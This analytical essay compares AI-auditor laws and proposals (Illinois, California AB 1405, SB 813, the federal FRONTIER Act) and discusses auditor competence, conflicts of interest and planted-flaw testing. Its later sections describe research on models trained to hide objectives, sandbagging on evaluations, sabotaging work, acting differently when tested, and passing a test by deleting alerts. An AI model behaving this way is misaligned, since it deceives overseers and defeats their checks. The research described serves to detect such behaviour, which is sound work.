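The Illinois act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but it doesn't define "financial interest." The ban clearly covers an auditor that owns a large block of the developer's shares. It is less clear whether it covers shares that an auditor's employees hold through a pension fund, or a large discount on the developer's products.

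The act also doesn't mention self-review, which means auditing work that the auditor helped to design, build or run. For example, a consultant might help a developer write its framework and later audit the developer's compliance with it. Even if the consultant owned no shares in the developer, it would be reluctant to criticize its own work. The requirement that the audit be "independent" and follow generally accepted standards might rule this out, but a specific ban would have made that clear.

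AB 1405 bans an auditor from evaluating any system, process or control that it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the developer. The law also forbids any financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. It therefore combines a broad principle with some specific rules, and the principle can cover ties the drafters didn't think of. But it leaves open how serious a tie must be. A firm that earns $5 million a year advising a developer on tax has a business relationship with it, but the developer and a regulator could easily disagree about whether that impairs the firm's judgment on AI safety.

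SB 813 instructs the agency to consider whether an IVO has any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses, and whether it can reach its conclusions freely. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to be independent of the AI industry as a whole. That requirement is hard to reconcile with a system in which AI developers hire the IVOs. The bill would leave conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary and would require IVOs to report their funding sources and check their own leaders and staff for ties to the industry.

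### How California softened AB 1405

Early versions of AB 1405 would have barred an auditor from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted law bars individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job only "while participating in the audit", according to the digests and final text that CalMatters reproduces. An auditor could therefore apply to the developer within days of signing the report.

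A later draft also barred auditors from auditing any company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version bars only individuals whose job at the company involved material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit. Someone who left a developer's sales team in June could audit its safety controls in July, while someone who left its safety team at the same time would have to wait until the following June. This change is easier to defend than the first one, because it still keeps out the people most likely to be reviewing their own work, and few AI safety experts have never worked for a developer.

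The legislature also moved the start date from 2027 to 2029 and dropped an express ban on disclosing confidential information, which leaves confidentiality mainly to contracts and professional codes. But it strengthened the bill, which already required auditors to enroll before their first covered audit. The final law also prohibits unregistered auditors from advertising or selling covered audits and lets the agency investigate complaints.

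### What the texts allow on payment

Illinois and SB 813 both let the developer pay the auditor but forbid fees that depend on the audit's result. AB 1405 has no such ban. Its general independence rule would probably prohibit paying an auditor double for a clean report, but "reasonable compensation" poorly describes what the law should prevent, because a fee of reasonable size can still depend on the result.

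None of the three state laws limits how much of an auditor's income may come from one developer or stops a developer from replacing its auditor after a critical report. An auditor with one large client could own no shares in that client, receive a fixed fee, and still be afraid of losing next year's contract.

### Access, and who reads the report

The Illinois act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. It doesn't mention the developer's staff, computer systems or model. A developer could argue that "materials" means documents, so the auditor has no right to interview an engineer or rerun a test. An audit without those rights would be unlikely to reach AAL-2 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit provision copies much of the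 Illinois wording but adds access to records, personnel and systems, which would settle most of this argument.

Illinois also lets the developer restrict how the auditor takes notes and whether the auditor may copy, keep or remove material. These restrictions can protect model weights and weapons-related information from theft. They could also prevent an auditor that checks the same controls for both states from complying with California's AB 1405, which requires auditors to keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years. The auditor and developer could probably agree on secure storage, but the developer would have a strong bargaining position.

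If a developer withholds something, a California auditor must describe in its report what was withheld. An IVO under the federal bill would have to do the same. Illinois requires the report to describe the information the auditor reviewed, but not what the developer withheld, so a reader would have to notice what was missing.

The developer receives the Illinois report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removed. State officials can request access to the report, but the statute allows redactions even then. The statute also exempts unredacted reports the state holds from public-records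 requests, although the audit clause doesn't require developers to hand them over.

If an auditor finds that a developer skipped a test and the developer redacts the finding as a trade secret, the Attorney General, who enforces the law and could challenge the redaction, may not know what was redacted.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would send its full report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether the plan was adequate. If the IVO found that an earlier favorable conclusion no longer held, it would have seven days to file a new report. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development or use. Officials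 could also challenge redactions in the public version of the report.

AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report only to the company it audited, so neither the public nor the state agency automatically sees it. The agency may learn of a bad audit only if someone complains. This is one reason the law protects an auditing firm's employees from retaliation for reporting misconduct.

### What happens if nobody does a proper audit

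Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million the first time it fails to have an audit. An AAL-2 audit could cost at least that much, so skipping the first one might cost no more than paying for it. Skipping audits is a poor long-term strategy, though, because later violations carry fines of up to $3 million, and it could also hurt a large developer's reputation. The act has no separate penalty for an auditor that does bad work.

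It also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. A developer must retain an auditor every year from January 1, 2028, but the 30-day deadline for publication starts only when the report arrives. The Illinois framework requirement starts on the same day, so an auditor who begins work that January will have no earlier period of compliance with it to examine.

In California, the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer it to the Attorney General after giving the auditor a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints against accountants. SB 813 requires the agency to write procedures for suspending IVOs. These procedures must take into account conflicts of interest, false statements, poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity.

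Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would lose its license if the models it verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it could show that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give IVOs a good reason to look hard for problems. It might also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness, which would protect their licenses but make their reports less useful.

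A licensed IVO would be largely immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The exception is death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A careless IVO could therefore lose its license but would owe victims nothing. Some protection is probably necessary, since no small testing company could pay for a billion-dollar disaster, but a cap on damages would have preserved more incentive to be careful.

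### Where the federal bill stands

The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23, and the bill was still pending there in early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on September 17 that none of the AI bills committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

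OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for third parties to assess AI developers' work. The endorsement is evidence that at least one large developer considers such audits feasible, but it doesn't show that the company accepts every clause about auditors.

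The bill would also replace state rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, explains that the bill would prevent states from imposing their own obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. It names the Illinois law as a target. AB 1405 might survive in part, since it mainly regulates auditors rather than developers.

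Replacing the Illinois law with federal law would change which developers must be audited. The Illinois audit depends on the $500 million revenue threshold, while the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit would apply to frontier developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A heavily funded laboratory with few customers could need the federal audit but not the Illinois one. IVO assessments would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period.

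Even without a federal law, Illinois allows a developer to comply by meeting federal requirements that the state has designated as equivalent. Those requirements must include independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the ones Illinois requires. A developer's voluntary promise to the federal government to hire an auditor would be unlikely to qualify.

### The White House deadline

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which had no deadlines. In December they agreed that by the end of the month they would hire external auditors, form internal safety teams and announce a timeline for technical safety controls, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

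The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The December commitment requires only that each company "hire an external auditor". It has no test of competence, list of forbidden ties between auditor and company, or rules on access, so a company could satisfy it with a three-week review of documents by a firm that also advises it.

The companies are supposed to hire an auditor a month before their January 31, 2027 deadline for putting minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place. This order is odd because an auditor needs criteria to audit against. It could work well if the auditor's first job is to comment on the draft standards, but the auditor would then risk reviewing its own advice later. Stan reports that each company will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by January 31 to review compliance.

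### Is it too early to require audits?

Business groups including NetChoice, the Business Software Alliance and the California Chamber of Commerce argue that laws on AI auditors are premature because there are no recognized standards for auditing AI and no certified auditors to apply them. If they are right, Illinois will require developers to buy audits that nobody can properly define, and a report from an unqualified auditor could give the public false confidence.

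The objection has some force against the Illinois act, which requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, "generally accepted auditing standards" refers to an established body of rules for examining accounts. Much of it concerns planning, evidence and documentation, which an AI auditor can use. But these rules won't help an auditor decide whether a developer tried hard enough to get a model to show its ability to design a pathogen. The FRONTIER Act uses "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods" instead of "standards", which is easier to satisfy but gives an auditor even less guidance.

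Supporters can reply that the other texts allow for missing standards. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The EU Code excuses a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator, and the federal IVO requirement would begin only after an organization with capacity is licensed. Illinois gives the field until 2028. Its auditors will mainly check whether a developer kept its promises, which they can do before experts agree on the best biological test.

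Waiting for standards also has downsides, as the delay to Europe's high-risk rules shows. Auditors learn partly by doing audits, and developers have little reason to pay for many of them unless the law requires it. This argument against waiting is strongest for checks on records, internal controls and broken promises. It is weaker for audits that must decide whether a model is safe enough, because a deadline can create demand for that judgment much faster than people can learn to make it.

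Many of the people making these arguments have money at stake. The trade groups represent companies that would pay for audits and might receive bad ones. Audit firms that call for mandatory audits would sell them, and accountants benefit from a California law that accepts their existing professional rules. SB 813 requires the state agency to consult AI auditors, IVOs and AI developers "as appropriate" while it writes the criteria for designating IVOs. These groups know the work better than most officials do, but auditors have a reason to prefer criteria that they meet and their competitors don't, and developers may prefer criteria that keep audits cheap. Consumer, labor and civil society groups are also on the consultation list, but they are less likely to have staff who can tell whether a proposed testing requirement is too weak.

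## What an auditor must know, and how to test it

The Illinois act requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence" but leaves open most of what the auditor must be competent at. The easiest way to work that out is to look at what an audit involves. If a developer claims its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, an auditor checking the claim must judge at least five things, beginning with the developer's threat model, its account of who might cause harm and by what steps.

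| Question for the auditor | What might have gone wrong | Main background needed |
|---|---|---|
| Is the threat model complete? | The developer tested whether the model can design a pathogen, but not whether it can rescue a failed experiment | The risk domain, here biology |
| Did the test draw out the model's full ability? | The testers used weak prompts or gave the model no tools | Machine learning |
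| Do the statistics support the claim? | The model failed 20 times, and the developer concluded that it can't succeed | Statistics |
| Do the internal controls operate? | Staff filled in the safety sign-off after the release | Assurance (the checking of company records and procedures) |
| Is the evidence authentic? | The test log comes from a different version of the model, or someone edited it | Security |

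The team also needs a lawyer, or someone who can read legal wording like one, because more testing could not have settled what OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

An auditor must know enough statistics to judge what a test result rules out. If a model fails a simulated attack 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, because a model with that rate has about a 5 percent chance of failing 20 times in a row. An attacker who can run the model a thousand times could succeed with a far lower rate.

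Judging whether a test drew out a model's full ability takes nearly as much skill as running the test. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to attack safeguards as hard as a determined adversary would, and to make sure the developer hasn't trained the model on the test. An auditor can check for such training by hiding distinctive dummy data among its private questions and later testing whether a new model recognizes it.

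Checking controls takes less knowledge of AI. The auditor picks a sample of releases, compares when each release was signed off with when it went out, and asks the people who signed off what they read beforehand. To check authenticity, an auditor might rerun some of the tests in the log, or compare statistical patterns in the tested model's answers with those in the public version's answers.

### Why competence belongs to a team

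Very few people have all of these skills. *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (ICAEW, 2025) reports on a panel at the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, where Cari Miller of the Center for Inclusive Change called AI assurance a "team sport". Miller would have a data scientist study a system's performance, but thought an organizational psychologist might be better suited to the governance work. Gareth James, a partner at the accounting firm EY, proposed that everyone involved should at least have used AI systems and helped build one.

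A team can still leave gaps if, for example, the biologist approves the questions and the engineer approves the prompts, but each assumes the other has checked which version of the model the developer tested. Brundage and colleagues would therefore make one lead auditor responsible for the whole audit, including any work by specialist subcontractors. They cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors must sign their findings.

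*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends that, if the team lacks some kind of expertise, the audit state how this limits its conclusions. A team without a biologist could report that staff signed off every release on time, but add that it could not judge the biological threat model. A legislature could require this disclosure without adding much burden, and readers would probably learn more from it than from a general statement that the team was qualified.

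Current practice falls well short of this. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI built into larger systems, found that over half of the documents it covered did not specify who the auditor should be. American aviation certification, by comparison, requires outside auditors to complete training in the industry's quality management standard.

### Accountants and safety researchers

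Most candidates for this work are either assurance professionals, such as accountants and IT auditors, or AI safety researchers.

The accountants' best argument is that they already report on whether a technology company's controls over security, availability and privacy work, and the company's customers rely on those reports instead of sending in their own inspectors. The Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* points out that accountants also work under a license and follow established standards on planning, judgment and skepticism. AI auditing has little of this yet. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, contrast it with financial, healthcare and software auditing, which have settled tools, metrics and expertise. The Illinois audit mainly covers whether a developer kept its promises and whether its controls work, so an accounting firm would find much of it familiar.

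The Journal of Accountancy article is partly a sales pitch, since its author works for the accountants' professional body, but it acknowledges that audits need other skills. Licensing rules require accountants to have people on the team who understand the subject. This helps only if the firm knows which skills it lacks, and an accountant who has never heard of elicitation won't think to hire someone who is good at it.

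In the article, Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware, an accounting software company, also explains that the vendor first considers its own risks and what it is trying to prevent, and that this later helps determine the audit criteria. That is sensible for a payroll system, whose risks are well known, but it could be dangerous at a frontier developer, where the worst problem may be a threat the company never thought of. An auditor who starts from the company's list could miss it too.

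Safety researchers can look for that threat themselves. They developed many of the methods for testing models, and when they doubt a low score, they can try to get the model to score higher. An accountant can establish that a developer ran its biology test on the right model and the right day, with the right approvals, without knowing whether the test was any good.

But research is poor preparation for some of an auditor's other duties. Researchers get credit for new findings, while an auditor has to repeat the same dull checks for every client and keep records another auditor can follow. Few researchers have had to work out whether a company's documents are false. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* concluded that the audits it reviewed looked more like evaluations than formal audits, partly because most of the people doing them were neither external nor independent.

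Which group should lead the audit depends on what the law requires. For a compliance audit like the one in Illinois, an assurance firm could reasonably lead, with safety researchers examining the testing. If the auditor must decide whether a model is safe enough, as the FRONTIER Act's licensed organizations would, the researchers should probably lead and hire accountants.

There may not be enough researchers to do all the audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving extra training to academics, including graduate students, many of whom have the technical skills and could use the income.

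### What personal certifications examine

A personal certification is a credential showing that someone met set requirements, usually including an exam. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers one called Advanced in AI Audit. It covers three areas:

- AI governance and risk, including types of model, regulations and data protection
- AI operations, including how companies manage data, develop and change systems, test them, and respond to incidents
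- AI auditing tools and techniques, which is largely about using AI to plan audits, collect evidence and write reports

Candidates for the certification must already hold an auditing or accounting credential. ISACA's own Certified Information Systems Auditor credential is enough by itself, but internal auditors and accountants with certain other credentials must also work in IT auditing or advice. The certification is therefore a way for auditors to learn about AI. A machine learning researcher who has tested models for ten years couldn't use it to learn auditing without first earning one of these credentials.

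Other courses train lead auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, a technical standard for the policies and processes an organization uses to manage AI. Miller told the ICAEW panel that certification as an implementer and auditor shows that a person understands conflicts of interest, can develop a targeted evaluation and knows which controls to test. This knowledge helps an auditor judge whether a company has a sound management system, but a company with an excellent system could still run a biology test that misses what its model can do.

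The nonprofit ForHumanity has a scheme that depends more on exact rules. According to its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023), certified auditors study and pass exams on the audit process and on criteria that a company either meets or doesn't. ForHumanity writes the criteria to match particular laws, such as European data protection law and New York City's rules on hiring software. Separate certification bodies employ the auditors and issue the certificates. Yes-or-no criteria have the usual advantages of exact rules, but it is difficult to write one for whether testers tried hard enough.

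There appears to be no published evidence linking any of these credentials to finding real faults. They may still be useful. The credentials are fairly new, and it is hard to count the faults an auditor missed when nobody knows how many there were. Still, a regulator that accepts one as proof of competence is trusting that the exam's designers chose the right questions.

Brundage and colleagues propose a certification that would fit the work better. Every candidate would have to pass a basic level in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and specialists could add endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity or capability evaluation. But a written exam would only test whether candidates know how faults are found, which doesn't show that they can find them in practice.

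### Testing auditors with planted flaws

A more direct test is to plant flaws in a model or a set of company records, give it to auditors who don't know what the flaws are, and count how many they find.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it. The objective was to exploit known quirks in the reward model, a program that scores answers during training in place of human raters, to get higher scores. For instance, the trained model might recommend films nobody had asked for. Four teams then investigated the model, and three found the objective.

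Access seems to explain much of the difference between the teams' results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without the data failed. One failure can't show whether that team lacked skill or only access. But Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, and simple methods that used only its inputs and outputs did not uncover the objective either. A regulator should therefore test candidates with the same access they will have in a real audit, because a good score earned with different access may be a poor guide to how well they will do there.

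The UK's AI Security Institute ran a harder test, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means doing worse on an evaluation than one can. One team prepared five models, of which two sandbagged and three were harmless but had odd behaviours meant to arouse suspicion. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

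The second team caught one of the two sandbagging models but also flagged all three harmless models, so it was right about only one model in five. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it got two right, slightly fewer than coin tosses would get on average. The team had prepared its methods in advance, so a research background doesn't guarantee success.

The test needed the harmless models because without them an auditor could get a perfect score by flagging everything. In a real audit, false alarms waste money and delay safe products, and a few of them give a developer a good excuse to ignore the next warning.

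Retraining on a single correct example was enough to bring out the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was an unreliable way to tell which models were sandbagging. But an auditor who only needs to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging.

### What a perfect score shows

Suppose an auditor finds ten planted flaws out of ten. If the auditor's true detection rate is p, and finding one flaw doesn't make finding another more likely, the chance of a perfect score is p^10. The lowest rate that the result supports with 95 percent confidence is the one at which a perfect score would happen only 5 percent of the time:

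p^10 = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74

A perfect score is therefore evidence only that the auditor detects at least about 74 percent of flaws. An auditor who misses a quarter of all flaws would still get a perfect score about one time in 18.

| Flaws found | Lowest detection rate supported, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 9 of 10 | 61% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% |
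| 59 of 59 | 95% |

A small test is also a crude way to separate good auditors from mediocre ones. If auditors must find nine of ten flaws to pass, one who finds 90 percent of flaws on average will fail about a quarter of the time, while one who finds 70 percent will pass 15 percent of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. An auditor who clears ten clean files could still have a false-alarm rate of 26 percent. If ten of 100 audited developers have a serious fault, an auditor who finds 74 percent of faults and flags 26 percent of clean developers would catch about seven of the ten and falsely accuse about 23 others, so about three out of four accusations would be false.

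These calculations assume that each flaw is a separate trial. Repeated runs on the same flaw are not separate trials, and three may provide little more evidence than one. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), an AI auditor looked three times for each flaw planted in models that predict patients' outcomes. It noticed all three times that one model had reversed the effect of age on the risk of death. In another model, it missed a reversed effect of a visual disorder all three times, though a simple script caught it.

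Finding 59 separate flaws would take a human team a very long time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that people can't retake a test once they know the answer, and that recruiting enough experts for statistically meaningful results is nearly impossible. For now, planted flaws are probably more useful for rejecting bad auditors than for certifying excellent ones. If an auditor finds only three of ten planted flaws, a regulator can be 95 percent confident that the auditor's detection rate is below 61 percent, and can act on that without a bigger test.

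### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

A planted flaw can be too easy to find. In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026), researchers first added a sentence to each paper naming the flaw in the same phrases that their detector searched for. The detector found every flaw. They then switched to removing evidence from the papers or rewriting sections as a researcher whose study had the flaw might write them.

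Scores on planted flaws can be too high, even when the flaws are planted carefully. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested an automatic checker of answers an AI model had drawn from databases. For the kinds of error that took judgment to spot, the checker newly blocked 70 to 91 percent of the planted examples. It blocked only 44 percent of the wrong answers the model had produced by itself. Checking database answers is a much narrower job than auditing a developer, so the gap may be a different size for auditors, but an auditor's score could easily be too high for the same reason.

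Researchers disagree about whether behaviors planted in AI models are easier or harder to find than ones that emerge naturally. In *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models with planted behaviors, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) warn that the narrow training used to plant the behaviors leaves traces that may make them easier to find. Taylor and colleagues think their sandbagging models may have been harder to catch than accidental cases, because the team that made them was trying to fool the investigators. They add that real sandbagging could be even harder to catch if a model adapts to the investigation.

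Test designers can at least ask other experts whether a flaw is realistic. *Tampered ML* (2026) altered experiments from published machine learning papers. Reviewers saw the original and altered versions side by side, chose which was sounder, and then judged whether the flaw was fair and would have mattered.

Most of these tests also leave out the company. Finding a hidden behavior in a model tests the machine learning specialist, but not the person who checks sign-offs or looks for forged logs. The file on a fictional developer, suggested earlier for comparing rules with principles, could also test a whole team if it contained faults in both the model and the company's records. Some faults could come from real cases, since an auditor who can't find mistakes that others have already made is unlikely to find new ones. For example, the file could include an audit that reports an impossible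 ratio, as many in New York did, or a test that a model passed by deleting the alerts it had set off.

### How much of the work AI tools can do

AI tools already do much of the searching. In July 2025 Anthropic tested an AI investigator on the model with the hidden objective, and it succeeded 13 percent of the time. When many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Another Anthropic tool, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, found seven of ten planted behaviors, but a person still had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

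On AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that an AI investigator identified the planted behavior in 35.5 percent of attempts with ordinary chat, and in 58 percent with the best additional tool. The scoring was generous, because the investigator could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. Its success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model to hide the behavior, and averaged 22 percent on the most difficult models. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) later reported 59 percent for a method that trains models to describe their own learned behavior, against 53 percent for the next-best tool in the same comparison.

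These scores probably understate what AI can do now. The AuditBench investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and much stronger ones are now available. But some of its failures came from misinterpreting the evidence. In one case, the planted behavior was that a model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of the evidence described this, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

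*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which people and AI tools did better together. Three of the five models tested would sabotage the company's work. An AI auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher using them classified all five models correctly within two hours. The AI auditor's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts but was lost when the tool averaged thousands of them.

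The test was fairly easy because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. The researcher, Sam Bowman, also does this job in Anthropic's real audits, and someone less experienced might not have known which transcripts to read.

AI tools can check the tests as well as the models. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five AI models looked for defects in a set of biology data-analysis tasks and together found 83 percent of the known ones. One of the models tested, Gemini 3.0 Flash, found 46 percent alone, but it listed 114 possible problems, so someone had to sort the real defects from the rest.

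Another weakness is that the audits can look artificial. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how well an AI auditor's transcripts passed for real use. The average score rose from 4.6 percent to 32.8 percent when the AI auditor had real system instructions, tools and code. Since some models behave differently when they suspect a test, an auditor may need those materials from the developer even if it never intends to read them.

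Even with these tools, people still have to interview engineers, including any who signed a form without reading it, and defend findings to developers who dispute them. But the tools change the skills a competent team needs, because a biologist and an accountant with good tools can now run tests that used to need several machine learning engineers. A regulator should test the people and their tools together, and repeat the test when the auditor switches its tools to a new model.

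## Which ties to a developer should disqualify an auditor

Testing auditors on a fictional developer with planted flaws measures whether they can find faults, but not whether they would report them, because no auditor owns shares in a fictional developer or hopes to work there. Auditors might have such ties to a real developer, so lawmakers have to decide which ties should disqualify an auditor and which only need to be declared.

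Ties to a developer matter most where an auditor has to use judgment. An auditor who owns shares in the developer is unlikely to forge a test log, but might sincerely conclude that two days was long enough to look for a dangerous ability. Broader legal requirements leave more room for this kind of bias.

### How each tie could affect a judgment

| Tie | How it could affect the audit |
|---|---|
| Shares in the developer | A critical report could make the auditor poorer |
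| Consulting work for the developer | The auditor may soften its findings to keep a profitable contract |
| Self-review | The auditor would have to criticize its own work, and may repeat the assumption that caused the mistake |
| A past job with the developer | The auditor may trust former colleagues too easily, or defend decisions it took part in |
| A hoped-for job | The auditor wants to impress the people it is auditing |
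| Dependence on the developer for access | A harsh report could be the auditor's last |
| Friendship, family or shared beliefs | The auditor may accept an explanation that it would check if a stranger gave it |
| Hostility, or a stake in a rival | The auditor may treat minor faults as serious |

An auditor who owns $2 million of a developer's shares loses $200,000 if a critical report lowers the developer's value by 10 percent. That could easily be more than the auditor earns from the audit.

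An auditor's dependence on the developer for access is harder to remove, because nobody can examine internal models without that access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR shared its main conclusions freely and kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. Nothing suggests that METR softened its conclusions, but an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason not to contest redactions, and outsiders can't tell how hard it contested them.

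A legal right of access, like the one in Illinois, would prevent a developer from shutting out an auditor for being critical, but the developer could still hire a different auditor the next year.

Shared beliefs are the hardest tie to assess. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, criticizes the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations that includes METR. Many members have connections to AI companies or to charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. They also share board members and staff. Bak-Coleman thinks these ties threaten the members' independence from the industry, but funders who worry about catastrophe may want evaluators to be strict. A more likely problem is that people with similar training and funders will look for the same dangers and overlook others.

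A strong opinion about AI risk shouldn't disqualify an auditor by itself, since most people who know enough to do the work have one. A narrower rule would exclude only people who have taken a public position on the claim they would be auditing. Someone who accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex shouldn't audit that release, and neither should someone who publicly defended the company.

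### Enron and the ban on consulting

Many current American rules on auditors' ties to their clients followed the collapse of Enron, an energy company, in December 2001. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Andersen had also done much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly reviewing its own work. Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether Enron's accounting made it too risky a client. They decided to keep Enron as a client and noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year.

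Because so many ties were present at once, the case can't show which one did the most damage. It does show a weakness in a common safeguard, limiting the share of a firm's fees that can come from one client. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often start to worry when that share reaches 10 or 15 percent. Enron's $52 million was less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so such a limit would not have excluded the firm. The money mattered much more to the Houston partners who ran the audit, and a useful limit would also have to consider how important the client is to them.

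The US Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bans a public company's auditor from also doing its bookkeeping or internal audits, designing its financial systems or providing several other services. The auditor can still sell services that aren't banned, such as tax advice, if independent directors on the company's audit committee approve, and the company must tell investors about the approval. Separate rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, bar members of the audit team from directly owning any shares in the client.

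Research on consulting fees has produced mixed results. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies paying their auditors relatively more for non-audit work showed more signs of manipulating their earnings. *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) questioned this finding after adjusting for the companies' performance.

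In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) looked instead at companies that had to correct their published accounts. They found no consistent link between corrections and the fees auditors charged for systems design or internal auditing, two of the services that Congress had banned. Companies that bought more tax services from their auditors had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditors understood the business better.

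None of these studies could assign consulting contracts at random, and a badly run company may need more advice. They give lawmakers a reason to doubt that all consulting is harmful, but they offer little evidence about the most direct kind of self-review in AI. A consultant who leaves a route to a pathogen out of a developer's biological threat model is unlikely to notice the gap as the developer's auditor. Brundage and colleagues would keep auditing strictly separate from consulting. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, would bar these evaluators from any other significant commercial business with those companies.

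### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period bars someone from an audit for a fixed time after a tie ends, or from forming a new tie for a fixed time after the audit. Sarbanes-Oxley has a narrow one-year period. An accounting firm can't audit a company if the company's chief executive or a top finance officer worked on that audit for the firm during the previous year, but a junior auditor could join the client's accounting department the day after the audit ended. SEC rules bar people who move from the client to the accounting firm from auditing any period in which they worked for the client.

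Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, bars an organization from auditing a platform if it sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. The organization must also promise not to sell the platform such services for 12 months after the audit.

For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction, but they don't specify a length. Twelve months would probably be enough for someone's knowledge of a developer's latest models to become outdated. It is less likely to weaken friendships, and it doesn't address any shares the person still holds in the developer. The person may also have written parts of a safety framework that the developer still uses, so a rule against auditing one's own work needs to apply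 for as long as that work is in use.

### Rotation

Rotation replaces auditors after a set time so that they don't become too comfortable with a client. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must step down after five years. The SEC added a five-year break before either can return, according to FindLaw. Some other partners can stay for seven years, according to the SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*. The firm can keep the client indefinitely under these rules, whereas the Digital Services Act limits the auditing organization to ten consecutive years.

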